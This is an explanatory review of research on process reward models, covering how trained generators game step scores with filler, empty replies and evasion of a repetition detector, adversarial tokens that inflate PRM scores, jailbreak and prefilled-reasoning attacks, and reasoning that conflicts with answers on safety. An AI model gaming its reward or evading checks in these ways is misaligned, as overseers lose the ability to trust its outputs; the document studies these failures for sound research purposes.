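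Some kinds of help for the evaluator would bring back the incentive to hack the reward. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an evaluator who consults a prediction market about the loan summaries. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in the summaries and correctly forecast a high reward, and the evaluator would then approve the hack without understanding it.

*RLHS* (2025) argues for showing evaluators more of the consequences of an assistant's advice. In simulated consultancy tasks and experiments with people, an assistant trained on feedback from evaluators who had seen simulated outcomes was more useful than one trained on immediate reactions. Immediate feedback can reward advice that only sounds good. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to address this single-step problem by other means, because approval based on outcomes gives the agent a reason to manipulate those outcomes.

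## Can a model exploit the step scores?

Generators trained only on PRM scores have learned to score highly without solving the problem. In a 2026 experiment, one generator learned to answer every problem with the same opening sentence, and the PRM gave it the maximum score. OpenAI's PRM was much more reliable in 2023, but it only chose among solutions from a fixed generator. Researchers have since found ways to train on step scores without this failure, and nearly all of these methods also check the final answer.

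### Choosing among a fixed generator's solutions

OpenAI's PRM, unlike its ORM, did not lose accuracy on the easiest fifth of the test problems when it chose among more solutions. The test favored the PRM because Lightman and colleagues had repeatedly retrained it on wrong solutions that earlier versions had scored highly. It had therefore already seen many of this generator's mistakes that it would probably have scored highly otherwise. A generator that changes during training could make new mistakes of this kind.

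The PRM still had blind spots. The paper's appendix prints four wrong solutions that fooled it, including the one about Alice's and Bob's coloured balls. In an algebra problem, the generator collected the linear terms on the left of an equation but forgot to change the right-hand side. In a long division, it dropped the leading zeros from a repeating decimal. It also claimed that a sequence repeats every 12 terms, when it repeats every ten. These are ordinary slips, and a tired teacher might miss them too. Four examples don't give an error rate, but over the whole test the PRM's top choice had a wrong final answer on 109 of the 500 problems. (It may have given some of those choices a low score.)

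Best-of-N puts only limited pressure on a reward model, because it can make any particular solution at most N times as likely to reach the user. If a generator writes some misleading solution once in a billion attempts, choosing among 1,860 solutions will select it less than twice in a million. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a limit for the whole distribution of solutions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{selected}\,\|\,\text{generator})\;\le\;\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

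The left side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For N = 1,860, the limit is about 6.5, regardless of the reward model's scores.

Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because each update starts from the generator that the previous one produced. A reply that was once extremely rare can become the usual one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the two methods on ordinary reward models, using a separate "gold" reward model as the standard of true quality. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-N did, both to improve true quality and to degrade it. The extra danger of reinforcement learning is that it can move much further from the starting model. Developers often add a penalty for this movement, but in these experiments the penalty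 did not measurably improve true quality at a given divergence.

More training data lets a developer go further, but only slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the divergence allowed. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, more optimisation stops helping. To double the useful divergence, a developer has to square the number of comparisons. The experiments used reward models trained on comparisons between responses, so the formula may not carry over exactly to PRMs.

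Some search methods lie between best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Sampling eight versions of each step and keeping the highest-scoring one can make a particular ten-step solution up to 8^10, or about a billion, times as likely without changing the generator. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) studied beam search, which keeps several of the highest-scoring partial solutions after each step. In one solution, the PRM gave a score of 0.973 to a step stating that 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which no number satisfies, and the search ended in a wrong answer.

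Song and colleagues attribute exploitable step scores to features unrelated to correctness, such as step length and stock phrases. They looked for these features in the PRM's activations, then averaged the score over versions with and without each feature. This improved accuracy on GSM8K and MATH without retraining the PRM.

### What PRMs respond to

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that deleting the problem from a PRM's input made little difference to how well it chose solutions. The deletion should ruin the PRM's scores if it checks each solution against the problem. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from Skywork to choose among 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator. The PRM raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5% when its input included the problem, and to 66.1% when it didn't.

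Other changes affected the scores more. Swapping in a different question had a moderate effect, and changing the numbers in the question had a large one, especially on GSM8K. Deleting all the working and leaving only the final answer had the largest effect of any deletion. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a text is coherent and consistent. This slightly overstates what the deletion test can show, because a solution usually repeats the important facts of the problem, and a human marker could often reconstruct the question from it. The large effect of changing the numbers also suggests that the PRM compares the question with the solution when it has both.

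Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in *Reward Under Attack* on two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, one from Skywork and the improved Qwen PRM. They had GPT-4o alter solutions or questions from ProcessBench, checked the alterations, and recorded how much each PRM's score changed. A good PRM's score should stay the same when only the wording changes, but fall when the solution no longer fits the question or contains a false assumption.

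| Alteration | Average change, Qwen PRM | Average change, Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Both PRMs passed the wording tests, but neither was reliable on the other tests. The paper says that Skywork catches swapped questions and Qwen mostly misses them, but its averages slightly favor Qwen.

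Tiwari and colleagues' own figures suggest that they overstate their case when they call current PRMs "fluency detectors" rather than reasoning verifiers. Changing the numbers in the question leaves the solution just as fluent, yet it lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.85 on average. The Skywork PRM's weak reaction to false assumptions may not be a flaw either. In the paper's example, the inserted assumption is that a and b are both greater than 20, and the solution then continues as before. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and an assumption that the solution never uses need not reduce that chance.

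The researchers then searched for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, using the PRM's weights to find the most effective tokens. They used eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition. Adding 100 tokens raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised its scores for eight solutions to 2025 problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The added tokens were mostly connectives, such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and formatting marks.

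The larger PRMs resisted this attack. On the 2025 problems, the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's average score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen PRM's fell from 0.29 to 0.25. Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution by the Qwen PRM's lowest step score, so the added tokens had to raise the score of the wrong step. Using the lowest score protects against extra text around a bad step, but not against a generator that learns to leave out any step that might be wrong.

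### A generator trained only on PRM scores

To test whether ordinary training would expose such weaknesses, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator on the AIME 2024 problems. They used GRPO, which compares several solutions to the same problem, with PRM scores as the only reward. They also recorded how often the generator's final answers were correct. One run used the small Skywork PRM and another the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM.

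With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3% to 4%. The generator had learned to write elaborate solutions that were usually wrong.

The researchers then had the trained generator solve AIME 2025 problems and rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. If better reasoning had earned the reward, the scores should have stayed the same. Before training, the generator's average score on these problems was 0.246. After training it was 0.641, and after rephrasing it fell to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

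$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%$$

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the rest to content. But the rest may not reflect better mathematics either, because accuracy on the training problems had barely changed.

Rephrasing hardly affected the scores in the earlier test, which used ordinary solutions and a larger Skywork PRM. The PRM's size may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that training led the generator to wording that is rare in ordinary solutions. A PRM can therefore pass a test on ordinary text and still reward style once a generator is trained against it.

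The Qwen PRM had resisted the search for adversarial tokens. But when it was used to train a generator, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The generator wrote "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and then stopped. That sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM that looks for the first wrong step does not lower the score.

The experiment was limited because it trained a small generator on a single year's AIME problems and gave no reward for correct answers. The problems were also so hard for this generator that it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. It therefore had little chance of earning high scores through correct reasoning, which made exploitation more likely than it would be on problems of suitable difficulty. The result shows that a generator can exploit a PRM when it is the only reward, but not how often a stronger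 generator would do so.

### Why filler and empty replies earn high rewards

Whether a model can exploit the step scores depends largely on how the training program combines them. Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of a correct solution scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.95. The generator could also add ten filler steps that score 0.9 each to the same solution, or write only a single harmless sentence that scores 0.99.

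| Rule | Correct solution | Same solution with filler | One harmless sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.65 | 12.65 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

When the step scores are summed, the filler adds 9 points, far more than the mathematical steps do. The other rules give the highest score to the sentence with no attempt at a solution.

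This can happen even when the PRM's individual scores are correct. A labeller following OpenAI's rules could well have marked the Qwen generator's opening sentence neutral, and Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive. Monte Carlo labels can also give filler a high score, because filler barely changes the chance of success. High scores for filler do little harm in best-of-N, since a fixed generator nearly always goes on to attempt the problem.

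Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 generator with PPO, and rewarded it for the sum of its step scores and for a correct final answer. The step scores came from a PRM trained on labels made with Math-Shepherd's method. On a problem that asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the generator wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula". The PRM scored these steps 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, although the generator never gave a formula. The generator went on to write steps that consisted of one word or an emoji.

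This reply earned a total reward of 146.42, whereas a correct answer earned 5 points in their setup. Even the worst of these steps scored above zero. At 0.2 each, 25 of them would earn as much as a correct answer.

The generator solved 24.9% of MATH test problems before training. Training on final answers alone raised this to 30.6%, but adding the step scores cut it to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Adding an ORM's score instead left it at 30.6%. Gao and colleagues suggest that an ORM adds little when the program can already check the answer.

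They proposed two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and turns any positive result into zero, so good steps earn nothing and only bad steps cost something. *Delta* replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one and leaves out the final step. All but one of the scores then cancel:

$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+\cdots+(r_{K-2}-r_{K-1})+r_{K-1}=r_1$$

The step scores contribute only $r_1$ to the total, however many steps the generator adds. Training with both remedies and the answer reward avoided the collapse and reached 31.4% accuracy, less than a point above the final-answer reward alone. Penalising or normalising for length was simpler but less reliable. In tests on artificially padded solutions, some repetitive solutions could still receive higher rewards than the correct originals.

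### Rewarding the weakest step

Cheng and colleagues tried to stop the exploitation by crediting each step with the lowest score still to come. They trained their PRM on the human labels in PRM800K. In best-of-N selection with 1,024 solutions per problem, it reached 62.6% on MATH, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. The generators then trained on about 8,000 MATH problems, many more than in the AIME experiment, and were capable of solving most of them.

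Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed by training step 25. By step 80, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's average score across five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent this. The PRM scored plans and general remarks higher than attempted calculations, which can be wrong, and summing the scores magnified the difference. One problem was to evaluate 1/cos² 10° + 1/sin² 20° + 1/sin² 40°, which equals 12. The generator wrote seven numbered steps about identities that might help, but never put in a number.

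With the minimum, training stayed stable for much longer. The table gives the average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Final answers only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Minimum step score only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Minimum step score, and final answers on 10% of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

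Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on final answers, and it needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH. This is good evidence that step scores carry useful information for training. But at training step 270, the PRM's score rose sharply while accuracy fell. The generator had begun to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The table doesn't show this failure because it reports the best version saved during each run, and picking that version requires known answers to check against.

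They attribute the failure to how a PRM scores each step, using only the question and the text so far, with no information about whether more will follow. It can therefore treat "Thank you" as a harmless start even when it is the whole reply. They suggest that a PRM that writes out its assessment might do better, and that developers should keep retraining the PRM as the generator changes.

The generator also learned to exploit how the program counted steps. In one version of the training, the formula penalised solutions with more steps even when their PRM scores were equal. The program used blank lines to separate steps, so the generator stopped writing them and put its whole solution into one step. The PRM could no longer judge the solution step by step.

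*PRPO* (2026) objects that the minimum discards most of the information in the step scores, especially the higher ones. It also argues that even perfectly estimated step scores are unsafe on their own if the algorithm compares each score with the average. For instance, if three sound steps score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, their average is 0.90, so training would make the third step less likely even though it is sound. *PRPO* therefore ties the step rewards to the outcome reward.

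### Requiring a correct answer first

The most direct defence against empty replies is to pay nothing for the process unless the answer is right. The practitioner's guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) contrasts this with simply adding the rewards together, which pays for good-looking steps even in a wrong solution. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, tested the difference. Their reward for a solution is

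$$s=\begin{cases}0.6+0.4\,\min(1,\,p/4) & \text{if the solution is correct}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

where $p$ is a score from 1 to 5 for the quality of the reasoning. A correct solution earns between 0.7 and 1, and a wrong one earns nothing however good it looks. If the two parts were simply added with the same weights, a wrong solution with a process score of 3 would earn 0.3.

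When Tu and colleagues replaced the condition with plain addition, accuracy fell from 45.7% to 39.1%. A softer version that gave wrong solutions partial credit reached 41.3%. Under plain addition, 34.2% of the wrong solutions had a process score of at least 3. Plain addition still rewarded correct answers, so the drop came from rewarding wrong solutions that had high process scores, not from removing the answer check.

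The test set had 46 problems, so 6.5 points amounts to three problems. The process scores came from o3-mini, a general language model rather than a PRM. Because the problems asked for proofs, o3-mini also judged whether each solution was correct by comparing it with a reference. Such a condition is only as strong as the correctness check, since a generator that could get o3-mini to accept a false proof would receive both parts of the reward.

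One can also keep the PRM's scores out of the reward. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compared two ways of combining a PRM with final-answer rewards. Adding the average step score to the reward led the generator to write increasingly long and repetitive solutions. If a solution has weak steps, adding filler steps that score well raises its average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 average 0.60, but adding 12 filler steps at 0.95 raises the average to 0.86. Using the PRM only to filter the sampled solutions avoided the problem and gave better accuracy than training on final answers alone.

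Another option is to phase the step scores out. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos, with extra reward for good habits such as inspecting its work. When the weight on this process reward was fixed, the agent overdid the habits and ran out of turns in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when trained only on outcomes. Reducing the weight to zero between the 20th and 30th updates kept the early guidance without the later harm. On three of the four types of task, the result was about the same as with outcomes alone (0.568 against 0.559). On the fourth, the agent improved by 0.141 instead of 0.050.

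Checking final answers does not fully prevent a model from exploiting the step scores. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run that also used final answers. The generator started to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so the answer check rewarded them. Training collapsed at training step 365, only five updates after the first such solutions appeared. When the researchers withheld the reward from repetitive text, the generator varied its wording enough to get past their detector.

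### When training on step scores has worked

In contrast to these failures, Wang, Li and colleagues reported in their 2023 Math-Shepherd paper that reinforcement learning on step scores beat an ORM by about two points on Mistral-7B. DeepMind's generator also improved in 2022 when it trained against a PRM. Gao and colleagues made their PRM's labels the same way Math-Shepherd did, so the labelling method alone cannot explain why their generator collapsed. But the models and training settings differed, and no one has run the two setups side by side.

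The amount of training is a plausible explanation for the different results. Cheng and colleagues' generators also improved for more than 200 steps before the exploitation began, so anyone who stopped at step 200 would have reported a success. DeepMind ran only five rounds, and its step-by-step selection gave no reward for length. That selection could still have favored a harmless remark over a risky calculation as the next step, but the generator had little time to learn this in five rounds.

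When majority voting overtook the PRM's choices on MATH, Wang, Li and colleagues thought their generator had become too strong for the PRM to judge well. The generator could also have begun learning to produce what the PRM overrated, and accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In mathematics, a developer can get some benefit from step scores by limiting how they add up and checking final answers. This does less to support OpenAI's broader claim. Lightman and colleagues preferred process supervision partly because a model might learn to exploit outcome rewards, but in these experiments the answer check limits the exploitation of the process rewards. For questions with no answer to check, such as Stuhlmüller and Byun's example of a policy's effects over 30 years, a developer would have to rely on a better PRM or on people reading the steps.

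The answer check also weakens the protection against tampering, because it credits every step for the final result. Under Delta, for example, a step's credit no longer depends on later step scores, but it still depends on whether the final answer is right.

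## Did the advantage lead developers to adopt it?

Lightman and colleagues hoped in 2023 that a negative alignment tax would help process supervision spread. Developers have favoured what performs best, but the best-documented choice for training models on maths problems is a program that checks final answers. DeepSeek tried PRMs, dropped them and explained why in January 2025. Researchers have since returned to judging the reasoning itself for proofs, which have no short answer to check, and in small safety experiments. In most of this work, language models judge the reasoning instead of people.

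### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs

In its 2024 DeepSeekMath work, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models openly, trained a generator on step scores. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Instead of step scores, it received one reward for a correct answer and another for marking off its reasoning in the required format. A program compared maths answers with a key and ran code against test cases. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

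In an appendix on failed attempts, the team gives three reasons for abandoning PRMs:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people cannot label enough.
- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

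Guo and colleagues add that PRMs are good at reranking solutions and can help guide a search, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small relative to the extra computation. They also caution that their failure does not show that PRMs cannot produce good reasoning models. The appendix gives no figures for these attempts, so it is better evidence of what one developer decided than of how PRMs compare with answer checking.

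Other research supports much of the reasoning. When the Qwen team built ProcessBench, even expert annotators often disagreed about faulty olympiad solutions. "Inevitably" may be too strong, since some generators trained on PRM scores alone improved for hundreds of training steps. But R1-Zero trained for thousands of steps, far past the point where those runs collapsed, though a step in one project isn't the same amount of training as a step in another.

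The third reason was that a generator can exploit a learned reward model. This also has little to do with steps, since it applies to ORMs too, and Guo and colleagues rejected both kinds for reasoning tasks. Their one objection to human guidance itself was that human patterns of reasoning might keep a model from finding better ones. OpenAI had counted human endorsement of the reasoning as the alignment benefit.

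### Why checking answers won

OpenAI's 2023 comparison did not include the method DeepSeek chose, which was to check final answers against an answer key. Uesato and colleagues had recommended outcome feedback for conditions like those of maths problems with short answers, where the check takes almost no effort and is hard to game. DeepSeek's choice was closer to their advice than to OpenAI's prediction.

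The scale of training matters too. R1-Zero learned from 512 solutions per training step, or about 5.3 million in all, 71 times as many as in PRM800K. A PRM would score most of those without human help, but it would need fresh labels as the generator changed. Solutions have also become much longer. On competition problems from 2024, R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and often went back to correct itself. OpenAI's labellers marked about 11 steps per solution and stopped at the first error, so they would have ignored everything R1 wrote after its first mistake, even if it later fixed that mistake.

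DeepSeek accepted a small performance loss to make its model's reasoning more readable. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. The reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. So a small positive alignment tax does not always prevent adoption, at least when users notice the benefit.

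R1's training also included some supervision of reasoning for safety. A reward model trained on 106,000 prompts, with responses labelled safe or unsafe, judged the whole response, including the reasoning, and gave it one score rather than scoring each step. For helpfulness, the team judged only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. The team used these learned rewards only in the last 400 training steps because longer use risked reward hacking.

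The resulting model was easy to jailbreak. When DeepSeek added jailbreak instructions to its safety questions, R1's rate of unsafe replies rose from 25.2% to 85.9%. For DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with the same base, the rate rose from 17.6% to 36.4%. An external risk-control system cut R1's rate of unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts to 4.3%, largely because 87.3% of the replies were then refusals. These figures don't establish whether step supervision would have made R1 safer, but they show that a developer can reduce unsafe output by adding a filter without changing the model's reasoning.

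Some developers still build PRMs. Alibaba's Qwen team released its improved PRMs in the same month as R1, and other researchers now widely use them to judge maths solutions. But releasing a PRM is not evidence that a company trains its main models with one.

Most of what is known about adoption comes from open models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their training than DeepSeek does. OpenAI's public documentation did not specify whether o1, a closed model, used process supervision, so o1 can't count as a case of adoption or rejection. OpenAI did describe o1's safety training, called deliberative alignment. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) lists it among methods whose reinforcement learning rewards depend on whether the final answer breaks the safety rules.

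### Grading whole proofs

When a problem asks for a proof that some number is irrational, the question already states the conclusion. Valid and invalid proofs can end with the same sentence, so an answer key can't be used to grade them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often approve proofs with obvious flaws. DeepSeek had rejected learned judges for R1, but it trained one to evaluate proofs.

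Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The team then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier, a language model that writes a critique of a proof and predicts its score. The reward was $1-|s'-s|$, so it was higher when the predicted score $s'$ was closer to the mathematician's score $s$.

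A verifier could still give a flawed proof the right score while citing a flaw that wasn't there. Experts therefore graded the critiques too, and a second model learned to predict their grades. Its predictions became part of the verifier's reward. The average grade this model gave the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before. But because the verifier was trained to earn high grades from the same model, part of the rise may come from learning to write critiques that the model grades highly, whether or not they are more accurate.

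The proof generator had to write a proof, criticise it and score it. Leaving out a term for correct formatting, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $m$ is the quality of its self-critique. Suppose the proof is fatally flawed and the verifier gives it 0. A generator that admits this in a sound critique earns 0.24, and one that claims a perfect proof earns nothing. PRM800K's labels contained no such reward for candour. It works only if the verifier catches the flaw, though. If the verifier wrongly gives the proof a 1, claiming perfection can earn the full reward.

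No person endorsed individual steps at any stage. Experts judged whole proofs and critiques, so their labels resemble the solution labels in OpenAI's small-scale experiment. People did no labelling in the last two rounds of training. Instead, the verifier wrote many critiques of each new proof, and the second model checked whether the reported flaws were real. A proof counted as correct if no critique found a genuine flaw. Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

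Mathematicians graded the trained model's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. For each of these problems, it started from 64 proofs, wrote 64 critiques of each proof and revised the most promising ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 critiques.

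This shows that judging reasoning can work, but it only partly supports OpenAI's argument. A proof consists of its steps, so a grader that reads them is also judging the outcome. The verifier grades only the finished proof, not any exploratory reasoning that came before it.

Formal proofs don't need a learned judge. In a language such as Lean, the author writes every inference in code, and a small program checks that each one follows from the rules of logic. If a proof fails, the program can report where, which provides a reliable step label without extra labeling. People have to accept the rules and confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, but they don't need to read the steps. A generator can't sway the checker with fluent prose, though it could still exploit a badly translated statement. A correct formal proof can also be hard for people to follow.

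### Maths-trained PRMs in other subjects

OpenAI's PRM did well on AP chemistry and physics questions in 2023, which raised the hope that its results would generalise. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested maths-trained PRMs on a wider range of subjects, using about 150 multiple-choice questions per subject from MMLU-Pro. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question. The table compares majority voting with voting in which each solution is weighted by the lowest score the PRM gave any of its steps.

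| Subject | Majority voting | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| All except maths | 56.6% | +0.4 | +0.7 |

The gains extend to physics and chemistry but are close to zero in other subjects. In philosophy or history, a gain of 0.3 points amounts to less than one test question.

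Step scores could still be useful in those subjects if the PRM learned from suitable examples. Zeng and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label the steps of 84,098 solutions across all 14 subjects, using definitions adapted from OpenAI's. In law, a PRM trained on these labels improved on majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen PRM. The baseline was majority voting, so this does not show that step labels beat outcome labels outside maths. In Lee and colleagues' matched comparison on MMLU-Pro, the PRM had no advantage over an ORM.

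The labels depended heavily on known answers. Zeng and colleagues checked a small sample by hand and agreed with the labelling model on 83% of the solutions it had marked correct. When they removed the reference answer and the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement fell to 7%. The method would have little basis for labelling solutions to a question that nobody can answer yet.

### PRMs trained for safety

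The evidence suggests that a PRM's ability to recognise good mathematics does not carry over to recognising dangerous suggestions. In *AURA*, Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on reasoning about everyday situations, such as whether someone who is driving should answer a text message. Measured against GPT-4o's labels for each step, four existing PRMs had F1 scores of 0.54 to 0.68 on coherence, but only 0.31 to 0.37 on safety. This supports the objection that a step can be "aligned" in OpenAI's sense of correct and well reasoned without being safe.

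A PRM trained on the safety labels scored about 0.8. Adak and colleagues used it to choose among eight replies to adversarial conversations from a benchmark called CoSafe. Averaged over five generators, attacks succeeded 17.4% of the time without the PRM, 13.0% with it, and 9.6% when the generator also criticised its own drafts first. The PRM was weakest on physical harm, where it misjudged more than 28% of cases. It failed to flag the danger of hiking along exposed ridges during a thunderstorm, and it sometimes approved risky advice that was well written.

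Scoring every step can also be a poor use of computing. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAFFRON-1*, attacked a Llama model by forcing its reply to begin with compliant words, and used a small safety classifier as the PRM. With roughly the same amount of computing, attacks succeeded about 50% of the time with best-of-N, 70% with beam search and 80% with a more elaborate tree search. Best-of-N calls the classifier once per reply, whereas the searches call it repeatedly. The classifier was an existing guard model not trained on step labels, so a better PRM might do better.

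None of these experiments trained a generator on safety steps and then measured both safety and performance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, came closest. Their model wrote several versions of each reasoning step, continued them to final answers, and rated each answer from −1 to 1 for helpfulness ($H$) and safety ($S$). The two ratings combine as

$$R = S\cdot H + 2S$$

A polite refusal with a safety rating of 0.9 and a helpfulness rating of −0.5 gets a reward of 1.35. Detailed instructions for a crime, rated −0.9 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, get −2.61, because helpfulness lowers the reward for an unsafe answer. The program passed these rewards back to the earlier steps, and the model learned to prefer the steps that had led to better answers. The table compares the results after three rounds with those of ordinary fine-tuning on the same pool of safety and helpfulness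 data. StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Llama-3.1-8B, StrongReject | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, StrongReject | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.41 | 85.6% | 0.38 | 87.5% |
| Prompted to reason step by step | 0.38 | 87.1% | 0.38 | 88.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.47 | 72.0% | 0.50 | 82.3% |
| Training on reasoning steps | 0.88 | 87.6% | 0.85 | 85.8% |

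The tax on GSM8K, measured before and after training, was −2.0 points for Llama and +1.7 for Qwen. Both models improved on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. This is much closer to the usual meaning of "negative alignment tax" than OpenAI's result, and the sign depends on the model and the test. Most of the improvement may come from teaching the models to reason about risks at all. After one round with equal amounts of data, Llama scored 0.70 on StrongReject using preferences between steps and 0.67 using preferences between whole responses. The step version also did slightly better on GSM8K and AlpacaEval.

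The researchers then trained a PRM on the same data and used it to select or guide the finished Llama model's responses, which added another 0.06 on StrongReject. The model itself had rated each step by the outcomes it led to, as with Math-Shepherd's labels, and no person had approved the steps.

*Don't Command, Cultivate* proposes a safety PRM, but the reinforcement learning it reports did not test one, because the reward model saw only the prompt and the final answer. That training raised the share of harmful prompts handled safely from 90.5% to 92.4%, a difference of four prompts out of 210.

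Rewarding final answers is still common in safety training, but some work in 2026 also rewards the reasoning. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's reasoning and answer conflicted on safety, for example when it reasoned towards helping with a crime and then refused. On the StrongReject benchmark, this happened in 23.6% of responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and in none from OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B. When an attacker wrote the opening of the reasoning, the rate for Google's Gemma4-8B rose from 5.8% to 37.4%.

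Zhou and colleagues blame training that rewards only final answers. That explanation fits DeepSeek's distilled models poorly, because DeepSeek fine-tuned them on R1's outputs without reinforcement learning, and R1's own safety reward had covered its reasoning.

Their remedy uses a language model as judge to reward both safe reasoning and safe answers. They report that it greatly reduced the contradictions and preserved helpfulness. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) has similar aims and also avoids a learned reward model, using a set of safety graders instead. In their evaluation, Zhou and colleagues count a trace as safe if, in a single sentence, the model recognises the harmful intent and refuses or changes course because of it. A generator rewarded by a similar standard could learn to insert such a sentence regardless of the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI's researchers feared this kind of result from strong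 training pressure on the chain of thought.
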